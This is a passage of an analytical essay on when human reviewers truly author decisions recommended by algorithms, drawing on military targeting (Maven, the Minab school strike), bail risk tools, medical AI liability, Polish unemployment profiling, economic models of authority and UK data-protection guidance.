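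The board recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. In an unclassified passage that Hawley quotes, it also called for training on scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". These would work much like planted errors, but without risking lives, because the training takes place in a simulator. An army that kept the results would know how often its crews caught errors in training before it sent them to war.

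### Experiments on trust in AI

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe an experiment on a similar task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft. Participants could revise their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system.

People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little more were the most inclined to rely on it too heavily, and this overreliance leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate how much they have. Participants' choices also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how the adviser's competence was described.

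If officers behave the same way, a short introduction to an AI targeting system could make them worse at reviewing its recommendations. The Patriot operators seem to have had roughly this kind of knowledge, since they were good at running the system but didn't know where it failed. The comparison is loose, though, because the participants were ordinary members of the public, and neither their careers nor anyone's life depended on the answer.

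### Maven and a vehicle in Syria

The main US targeting platform today is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to find people and vehicles in surveillance video. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports on Maven's role in a 2019 raid in Syria against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Most US surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men, and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim.

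By Shabibi's account, Maven detected a vehicle and the commander in Syria decided to attack it. The commander therefore did more than decline to use a veto, and has a strong claim to have authored the strike. But Maven also influenced which decisions the commander faced, because without it the vehicle might have gone unnoticed. A tool that finds more possible targets gives people more chances to be wrong, even if they consider each one. Shabibi disputes the claim that Maven has made US strikes more accurate or less harmful to civilians.

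### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. The strike reportedly killed more than 120 children, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A United Nations mission put total deaths at 157. Just Security describes news reports that a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces had likely hit the school because outdated Defense Intelligence Agency target data still listed the site as military.

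Commanders used Maven heavily in the campaign. The Arms Control Association reports that Maven combined radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and proposed munitions and angles of attack.

It is less clear whether Maven proposed the school as a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site.

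The early accounts mostly cleared the software of blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people had made the mistake. Semafor noted that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent satellite photos with older ones.

Suppose a system recommends striking a building because a database lists it as a naval facility. A conscientious officer follows the procedure and checks the database, but this can't independently confirm the listing because the system relied on the same entry. If the building is actually a school, more time spent checking the database wouldn't reveal the error. The officer would have no reason to refuse the strike, even if they would never knowingly bomb a school.

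Later reports suggest that some people did have grounds for refusing. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed CNN's finding that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. KEYT, which carried a related CNN report, said senior commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war.

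A warning that information is years old is a good reason to wait until someone has looked at a recent photograph, even though the warning doesn't reveal that a building has become a school. If the reports are correct, the commanders judged that speed was worth the risk of hitting some wrong buildings. Because they made that judgment themselves, they are authors of the decision to strike on old information, even if none of them had heard of the school. An officer further down the chain of command who never saw the warnings would have a much weaker claim to authorship.

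Better information about the building also existed, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of US press coverage of the Pentagon investigation by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. A US intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

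According to the same coverage, investigators listed overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images among the causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. The staff, like the radiologists who missed more cancers when the AI left an image unmarked, seem to have treated the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong.

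These findings remain provisional. In mid-October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would not release its report before the midterm elections. On October 20, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth said the investigation was still going on (transcribed in Rupar, 2026). Three days later, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but a human could have made the final decision by approving an entry in an old database.

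The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes could prevent a similar strike if the AI compares each database entry with recent images. If it only compares entries with others in the same database, it will approve the next converted building, as the officer in the example did.

### What the rules require

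The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On its face, this means the weapon must make judgment possible, but no one has to exercise it each time the weapon fires. A strict reading of "appropriate" could require more. The directive also calls for testing and training, which might have helped the Patriot operators. But it governs weapons, so software that only recommends targets and leaves people to decide whether to fire falls largely outside it.

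In September 2026, Congress heard testimony that human approval may not be enough to secure human control. That November, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon, met in Geneva. They extended their work on an instrument for autonomous weapons but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. If they eventually require only that a person approve each target, B.'s 20-second check would comply. To rule out such a check, they would have to specify what the person must examine before approving a strike.

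## What it costs a reviewer to override

A reviewer who examines every case may still approve a recommendation they think is wrong, if refusing it would cause them enough trouble. The immigration officers discussed earlier needed a supervisor's permission to release someone against the tool's advice, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target falls behind by stopping to question one. Other reviewers risk a lawsuit, a lost election or extra paperwork if they refuse. They all keep the formal power to refuse, so the plain veto criterion makes them authors of whatever they approve, however hard it is to refuse.

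### How a cost changes the decision

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a recommendation can change what a judge believes, because it contains information about the defendant. It can also change what the judge prefers, because departing from it carries a penalty. The information tends to improve decisions, but the penalty makes them worse by discouraging the judge from acting on what they learned in the courtroom.

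In the simplest version of the model, the judge pays a fixed cost, *k*, for any departure from the recommendation, whether or not the departure turns out to be right. The judge then overrides only if the expected gain from deciding otherwise is greater than *k*. For a recommendation to detain, that means:

(1 − *p*) × *J* − *p* × *R* > *k*

Here *p* is the judge's estimate, after considering the recommendation, of the chance that the defendant would miss court or be rearrested if released. *J* is the harm of jailing someone who would have appeared in court and not been rearrested, and *R* is the harm of releasing someone who misses court or is rearrested.

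Suppose the magistrate sets both harms at 100 and, after hearing a defendant, thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she would get into trouble. The expected harm is 70 if the magistrate jails her and 30 if they release her, so overriding would reduce the expected harm by 40. With this same belief, the magistrate releases her if *k* is 10 but signs the detention order if *k* is 50.

| Cost of overriding (*k*) | Decision about this defendant | Risk below which the magistrate releases people |
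|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release | 50% |
| 10 | Release | 45% |
| 50 | Detain | 25% |
| More than 100 | Detain | None |

In the last row, the magistrate would jail even a defendant they were certain was harmless.

McLaughlin and Spiess think a fixed cost best describes an organization that deliberately charges for departures. In their main model, the cost applies only when a departure turns out to be a mistake, as when a magistrate gets into trouble because a defendant released against advice commits a crime. If that trouble would add 100 to the harm of a mistake, a 30 percent chance of a mistake has an expected cost of 30, and the magistrate still releases the defendant. If it would add 150, the expected cost is 45, and the magistrate detains her. A magistrate who was certain the defendant was harmless would release her in either case, because the expected cost would be zero. Fear of blame therefore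 discourages overrides mainly in doubtful cases, while paperwork can discourage them even in clear cases if little is at stake.

The extra penalty for a mistaken override can come from the judge's own reaction. People often feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and a judge may treat the recommendation as the baseline for losses. A judge who felt mistakes made against advice two and a half times as strongly as mistakes made following it would act as if facing the extra 150.

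Reviewers usually face more outside pressure over one kind of error than the other. A judge who releases someone against advice may see that person arrested a week later, but nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to be sued. So a reviewer can face worse consequences for overriding a cautious recommendation than for overriding a risky one. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a recommendation can even make decisions worse than they would be without one, and they suggest that tools give no recommendation in borderline cases.

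### Kentucky's bail recommendations

A change in Kentucky's bail law let Albright separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. From March 2011, court staff used a checklist to score each defendant from 0 to 24. An officer phoned a judge within a day of the defendant's arrival in jail, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but not the exact score.

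A law that took effect on June 8, 2011 recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk (a score below 14). It made no recommendation for those at high risk and did not change the scoring. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases and found that lenient decisions became more common below the cutoff after the law took effect. Compared with high-risk cases, they rose by 15 percentage points in low- and moderate-risk cases, from a starting rate of 31 percent. This is what we would expect if a recommendation shifts blame as well as providing information. If it only provided information, the law should have changed nothing for judges who already knew the risk level.

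Albright also compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, before and after the law, and estimated an effect of 6.2 percentage points on a base of 16 percent. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have been responding to new information. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Adjusting for the rest gave an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient decisions for these marginal cases. Leniency also rose by about 15 points for people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors, even though any judge could already see that they were low risk.

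Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) quotes Albright as saying that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Albright also cites judges in New York who routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. Going against a recommendation can expose an official to more blame. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

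The court records don't show what judges were afraid of, and some may instead have done what they thought lawmakers wanted. Either way, the recommendation changed the outcome for about five or six of every 100 defendants near the cutoff, even though it gave most judges no new information about the defendant.

Those judges may still have authored their decisions. A judge who had always thought such defendants should be released, but feared bad press, could now act on that view. The recommendation made leniency less risky, so it may have made some decisions more the judge's own. Judges also still set money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it, by Albright's figures. We would expect this when an override takes a few words and harshness attracts little blame.

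### Judges before an election

An election changes what a judge risks by making a mistake, but it doesn't change the tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

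Defendants who came to court in the week before the vote were presumably no more dangerous than those who came a month later, but a judge who released one before the vote against advice risked an opponent using the release in a campaign advertisement. Some of the change may have occurred because judges were tougher in general before an election, which would raise agreement with recommendations to detain even among judges who ignored the tool. The extra scrutiny had little effect on how many defendants missed court or were arrested again, so it doesn't seem to have made judges better at using the recommendations.

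### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

The most obvious risk to a doctor who mistakenly overrides an AI system is a malpractice suit. Legal scholars, however, used to worry mainly that doctors would be afraid to follow an AI system when it departed from standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with new American participants and added German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts where American courts use juries.

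Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

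| AI advice and doctor's response | US public | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups thought less of a doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. But that doctor had departed from standard care as well as from the AI, so the effect of disagreeing with the AI is clearer when comparing doctors who gave the same dose. Americans rated a doctor 0.42 points lower if the AI had advised against the dose given, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. The German results were less consistent. Physicians clearly penalized disagreement with the AI only when the doctor gave the nonstandard dose, and the German public only when the doctor gave the standard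 one.

The penalty is modest, since even the lowest average was above the middle of the scale. The experiment covers only one medical scenario and measures opinions about reasonableness rather than verdicts. Because the patient always came to harm, the penalty is one that applies only when an override goes badly. Tacconelli and colleagues nonetheless conclude that a doctor worried about liability should overrule standard advice only with a firm belief that the alternative is significantly better. This is close to the rule in the model, with fear of a lawsuit as the deterrent.

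Hospitals can change the legal risk a radiologist takes by overriding an AI. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, summarize an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues about a radiologist who missed an abnormality. Potential jurors held the radiologist more liable if an AI system had found it, but less liable if they also saw data on the system's accuracy. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a malpractice case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and treatment then made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once.

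Record-keeping can make it legally riskier for a reviewer to override the AI. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A lawyer could then show a jury which findings the radiologist had dismissed. The same article cites a survey in which more than half of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

### Paperwork in Polish employment offices

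The cost can also be purely administrative. In 2014, Polish employment offices began using an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, or "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed* that the algorithm used 24 pieces of information and that the clerk was supposed to make the final decision. Clerks had to explain their choice only if they changed the computer's category. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that clerks changed fewer than 4 percent of the profiles.

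The law called for help suited to each person's needs, but a case study by Mazur found that the algorithm departed from the law in ways that reflected political decisions. A clerk who followed the law's broader criteria might therefore have had to justify disagreeing with a formula that didn't match them. *Between the Algorithm's Recommendation and the Individual's Will* argues more generally that an organization's rules about who must justify a decision can make it harder to depart from a machine's recommendation, and that an account of autonomy has to include such rules.

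It is hard to say how much the rule contributed to the low override rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, identifies policy, organization, professionalism and technology as influences on whether clerks really oversaw the algorithm. The gain from an override may also have been small because the offices had little help to offer. Shortly before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in any employment program.

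Some clerks also found a way to disagree without overriding. Niklas reports that for many clerks the computer was the definitive decision-maker, while others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk could do this by changing an answer in the questionnaire until the computer produced the desired category. The office's records would then show the clerk agreeing with the algorithm, so the burden of overriding hid the clerk's authorship of the decision without removing it.

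### Whether a cost defeats authorship

People author many acts that they badly wanted to avoid. Aristotle's example is a captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm. The captain would much rather keep the cargo, but weighs it against the lives of the crew and decides to let it go. The decision is still plainly the captain's, despite the storm. A defender of the veto criterion can say the same about the magistrate who jails a defendant when *k* is 50, because that magistrate knew the case and considered what a release might do to their career before deciding.

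This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that pressure alone removes authorship. But the captain can tell the cargo's owner exactly why it went overboard, while the detention order implies that the defendant is too risky to release, and the magistrate believes the opposite. The magistrate authored the choice to let the defendant go to jail to avoid trouble, and may deserve more blame for it than a colleague who never opened the file. But the judgment that the defendant was too dangerous to release came from the tool, and that is the judgment she would want to challenge.

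For the same reason, a reviewer's "own standards" for a bad recommendation must be about the case. If they included the reviewer's career, any recommendation whose refusal would do that career too much harm would count as good, and the magistrate would have an effective veto no matter how harmful it was to use.

A large enough penalty for overriding also produces rubber-stamping, even when the reviewer is attentive. When *k* is above 100, the magistrate would sign any order to detain, even after reading every page and forming a careful view of every defendant. Someone usually imposes this penalty, unlike the storm the captain faced. If a court administrator dismisses any magistrate who overrides the tool, the policy of following it is mainly the administrator's.

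When overriding is less burdensome, the magistrate has more room for judgment, but that judgment is harder to detect. Suppose the magistrate privately disagrees with 200 of 1,000 recommendations to detain, and the expected gains from overriding those 200 are spread evenly between 0 and 100.

- If *k* is 10, the magistrate overrides 180. Of the 820 approvals, 20 go against the magistrate's own view, or about 2 percent.
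- If *k* is 50, the magistrate overrides 100. Of the 900 approvals, 100 go against the magistrate's view, or 11 percent.
- If *k* is above 100, the magistrate overrides none, and 20 percent of the approvals go against the magistrate's view.

In the last case, an approval provides no evidence of agreement. An outsider who already knew that the magistrate agreed with 80 percent of recommendations would learn nothing more from a signature. Overrides become better evidence of disagreement as overriding becomes more burdensome, because a magistrate will then override only when they disagree strongly. So a magistrate who overrides despite a heavy burden has very likely made that decision their own, but we can't infer that they agreed with the recommendations they approved.

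### Whether approvals should need reasons too

Some overrides might improve if they took a little effort. Participants in the Swiss experiment changed estimates often, which made their predictions slightly worse. If each change had required a sentence of explanation, they might have left alone the estimates they expected to improve only a little. But the effort discourages overrides that the reviewer thinks are unimportant, which aren't always the mistaken ones. A judge who is sure that people from out of state will flee would gladly write the explanation.

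Requiring a judge to give reasons could do more than an equally burdensome fee, because the judge has to look for something in the file that supports the override. A judge who starts to write "no local address" might stop to ask whether that predicts anything. This benefit depends on how much explanation the rule requires, and Kentucky's two-word explanations probably prompted little reflection.

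If writing reasons improves judgment, it should improve approvals as well. Requiring reasons for both approvals and refusals would also even out the effort. When each takes three minutes of writing, the magistrate can return to releasing anyone whose risk is below 50 percent. The European guidelines on automated decisions support a rule like this, since they require human oversight to be more than a "token gesture". But *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human involvement meaningful.

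The obvious objection to requiring reasons for approvals as well as overrides is the time it would take. If a magistrate approves 950 recommendations and overrides 50 in a year, at three minutes per explanation, the overrides take two and a half hours to explain and the approvals more than 47. A court could instead select one case in ten at random and require reasons in those cases whichever way the magistrate decides. Requiring reasons for every override but only a tenth of approvals would save nearly as much time, but a magistrate could still usually avoid giving reasons by approving.

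The rule would also have to exclude reasons that take no effort to give, such as "I agree with the assessment". The independent support requirement in *Loomis* is a useful model, because a magistrate can't meet it by copying the score.

Requiring the same paperwork for accepting and overriding a recommendation would not equalize the blame, since the magistrate would still face the headlines if a released defendant committed a crime. But reasons written at the time could reduce that blame by showing that the magistrate had considered the risk, much as a second reading of the scan seems to have helped the radiologist with mock jurors. A duty to give reasons could make an override take slightly more effort but leave the magistrate much less exposed if it later turned out badly.

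## What a reviewer must know for a veto to count

Making it easy to refuse a recommendation helps only reviewers who can tell which ones to refuse. Even if the court removes the paperwork, shields its magistrates from blame and gives them an hour for each case, a magistrate who has nothing to compare the tool's recommendation with will still sign it, and will usually be sensible to do so.

### Formal and real authority

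*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). Top executives, for example, have formal authority over their company's divisions but often approve whatever the divisions propose.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and some would be disastrous. Each person can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E*, and then picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If she fails, she knows only that the subordinate's favorite tends to be good for her too, while a project picked blindly might ruin her. So she approves what the subordinate proposes. If the subordinate is informed with probability *e*,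 the subordinate's real authority is:

(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose the magistrate learns enough to judge 10 percent of cases, and the tool has good information about 95 percent. The tool then has real authority in 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the magistrate has formal authority over all of them but really decides only 100, while the tool decides 855. In the other 45, neither has enough information. The model assumes that nothing is done in those cases, but a court can't do nothing with a defendant.

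Ignorance also lowers the override rate. Suppose an informed magistrate would agree with 95 percent of the tool's recommendations. The magistrate and the tool both have enough information in only 95 of the 1,000 cases, so the magistrate overrides about 5. A magistrate who knew enough to judge every case would override 47 or 48.

Aghion and Tirole write that an uninformed superior "optimally rubber-stamps" a proposal, because approving it is her best option given what she knows. She need not be lazy to do this, but she would have approved a worse proposal just as readily.

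She also has less reason to investigate when her subordinate is often informed. Her gain from becoming informed is proportional to 1 − *αe*, where *α* is the share of her best possible result that she gets, on average, from the subordinate's favorite, and *e* is the probability that the subordinate is informed. If *α* is 0.9, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts that figure from 0.55 to about 0.15. Overload and urgency make matters worse. Aghion and Tirole mention outside examiners who get involved only once a thesis is finished, when they usually have to accept it.

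Even an uninformed superior can sometimes use her authority well. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole suppose that one project would harm her and that her subordinate can prove which projects are safe. She can then refuse to approve anything until she sees the proof. Before the strike on the school in Minab, a commander who knew nothing about the school, only that target databases go out of date, could have used a veto this way by refusing to approve a strike on any building without a recent photograph of it.

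### How a better system weakens the reason to learn

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to a person working with an AI system. The AI needs no motivation, but the person must decide how much effort to put into learning about the options. A person who learns nothing can still follow the AI's recommendation, so the better the AI is, the less they lose by not learning about the options themselves.

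In a simple version of the model, a person with the final say becomes informed with probability 1 − *βq*. Here *q* is the chance that the AI identifies the employer's best option, and *β* is how good that option is for the person, compared with their own favorite. The table covers a case where *β* is 0.8 and the person's favorite is worth 90 to the employer, out of a possible 100.

| AI's chance of identifying the best option | Person's chance of being informed | Average value to the employer |
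|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 90 |
| 50% | 60% | 74 |
| 80% | 36% | 84 |
| 95% | 24% | 94 |

A mediocre AI leaves the employer worse off than no AI, because the person stops looking before the AI is good enough to make up for it. With these numbers, the AI has to identify the best option more than 90 percent of the time to be worth using. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer might prefer a less reliable AI than it could build, or one whose choices annoy its staff, so that the staff keep paying attention.

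The model gives some support to defenders of the veto, because people learn more when they have the final say. If the AI in the last row had the final say instead, the person's chance of being informed would fall from 24 percent to 5 percent.

The exact figures depend on how burdensome the model assumes effort to be, and some people check carefully out of pride or a sense of duty. The model is too optimistic in another respect, because its AI either identifies the best option or recommends nothing, whereas a risk tool scores everybody. A magistrate who stops checking therefore adopts the tool's mistakes along with its successes.

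### Facts that the system lacks

"Informed" can mean several things, and a reviewer can be informed in any one sense without the others. A magistrate who hears that the defendant's sister will drive her to court has a fact that the tool lacks. A magistrate who has seen the tool do badly with teenagers understands where it fails. A magistrate with twenty years' experience may be able to decide most cases from the file if the tool breaks down.

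Extra facts help only a reviewer who knows how to interpret them. The skilled bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw the same reports as their colleagues but made better use of the details that the tool ignored. A recommendation can also affect how the reviewer interprets the facts. If the screen already shows "high risk", a nervous answer in court may sound evasive.

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where 199 people chose ingredients to make pictured meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. Taken together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs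 that helped most, so a hospital that let its staff choose the software might end up without those designs.

Fogliato and colleagues had a less encouraging result with professionals in *Who Goes First?* (2022). They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's output were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

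Judging first therefore seems to have made the radiologists more independent but no better at choosing which advice to reject. That would raise both the catch rate and the false override rate. More of the findings would be the radiologists' own, including some wrong ones. The extra step didn't lengthen the task, so a court that tried it might not need more magistrates.

### Knowing where the system fails

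Software designers often try to help reviewers find errors by having the system explain its recommendations. If a tool lists the factors behind a recommendation to detain someone, a magistrate may notice that they include a charge prosecutors had dropped. But an explanation also gives the reviewer reasons to accept the recommendation.

Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and her colleagues tested how explanations of AI recommendations affected people screening entries for a global health competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries, and OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each one. One group worked without AI, another saw only the recommendations, and a third also saw written reasons for them.

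In an early version of the results, people with AI were 19 percent more likely to side with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejecting an entry. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* reports that people were more likely to accept an incorrect recommendation if it came with reasons. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, evaluators passed up promising projects that an expert panel had favored.

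"Incorrect" here means that the AI disagreed with human experts, who can also be wrong about a new project. An evaluator who considered the AI's reasons and changed their mind may well have authored the rejection, even if it was a mistake. In the early results, the groups with AI also did better overall than the group without it. Still, a language model can argue fluently for either verdict, so fluency is poor evidence that a verdict is right.

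Explanations probably help most when they point to something the reviewer can check, such as a dropped charge. An evaluator with a few minutes per entry can't easily check a claim that a clinic in another country will fail to attract patients. That may be why explanations roughly halved automation bias in the mammography simulation described earlier but seem to have made matters worse in the competition.

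Some reviewers would rather not have an explanation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute also describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers. They wanted the AI's predictions but avoided learning the reasons behind them when fairness conflicted with their financial incentives. A loan officer who suspects that the tool penalizes a minority group and declines to find out lacks the knowledge to review its recommendations properly. But the officer is an author of at least the choice to stay ignorant.

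A magistrate needs the tool's track record, broken down by type of case, because even a good explanation of one recommendation doesn't show how often the tool is wrong about similar people. If the tool's predictions were right for nine in ten defendants over 40 but only six in ten teenagers, the magistrate would know to read the teenagers' files more closely.

### The skill to judge without help

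A reviewer who relies on a system for long enough may lose the ability to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the colon with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. AI software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centers switched it on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of examinations without AI and 25.3 percent of examinations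 with it, so even with AI they did no better than before.

But the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed or the patients different. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Sánchez searched for direct evidence that AI erodes clinicians' skills and found only this study.

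A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
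| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results barely changed. The plausible range for the change in their odds of finding a polyp runs from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise, which excludes the 31 percent fall estimated in Poland. The comparison isn't exact, because the Norwegian trial didn't count the smallest polyps, which are probably the easiest to miss. The Polish doctors also knew they would have the software again on another day. If that made them less attentive on days without it, their results fell because they lost concentration rather than skill.

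Together, the studies show that loss of skill is possible but not that it usually happens. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but afterwards they were no better than when they started, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. This raises the separate concern that doctors who train with AI from the beginning might never learn to notice what it misses, though nobody in the trial had trained that way.

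### Legal duties of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case, covers only solely automated decisions, so an organization can avoid it by having a person take a real part in the decision. Regulators have therefore had to explain what counts as a real part. According to the ICO's 2019 summary of European and British guidance, reviewers must have the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation, must weigh and interpret it, and must not apply it routinely. The plain veto criterion requires the authority but not the competence. Data Protection Report adds that, in the ICO's view, reviewers should also be confident that nobody will penalize them for overriding a recommendation.

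Britain has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose text appears in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The new rules took effect on February 5, 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes them as replacing a general ban with a more permissive system of safeguards. A British employer that puts the safeguards in place can now often admit that software rejects its applicants, so it has less reason to pretend that a manager decided.

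Under draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer assesses each decision while there is still time to change it, has the discretion to do so, understands the system's logic and limitations, and considers the data behind its output. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed.

Helping to design the system doesn't count as involvement either, because it happens before anyone has looked at a case. But the ICO accepts that a person can decide in advance by setting a simple rule. If a business chooses which payment cards to accept, it has made the decision to refuse the others, even if a machine turns them down. The magistrate's rule about thefts under $50 would count as deciding in advance, but a policy of following the tool would not.

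The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies the test to hiring in a case study where software rates applicants green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although the manager could have reversed any of them. If the same manager weighed a green applicant's answers, that decision would be a human one. This result is sensible, because someone with a veto over every decision may be the author of only some of them.

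Most of the employers the ICO engaged with believed their managers were meaningfully involved in hiring decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84 percent of organizations using AI said they check its output. As the hiring case shows, this answer is weak evidence of meaningful involvement, because organizations may count a glance at the output as a check.

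The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A later code will carry more weight, because courts will have to take it into account. In the parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) lets a minister specify by regulation which cases do or don't have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use that power to settle the legal question for a whole class of decisions without changing what any reviewer knew.

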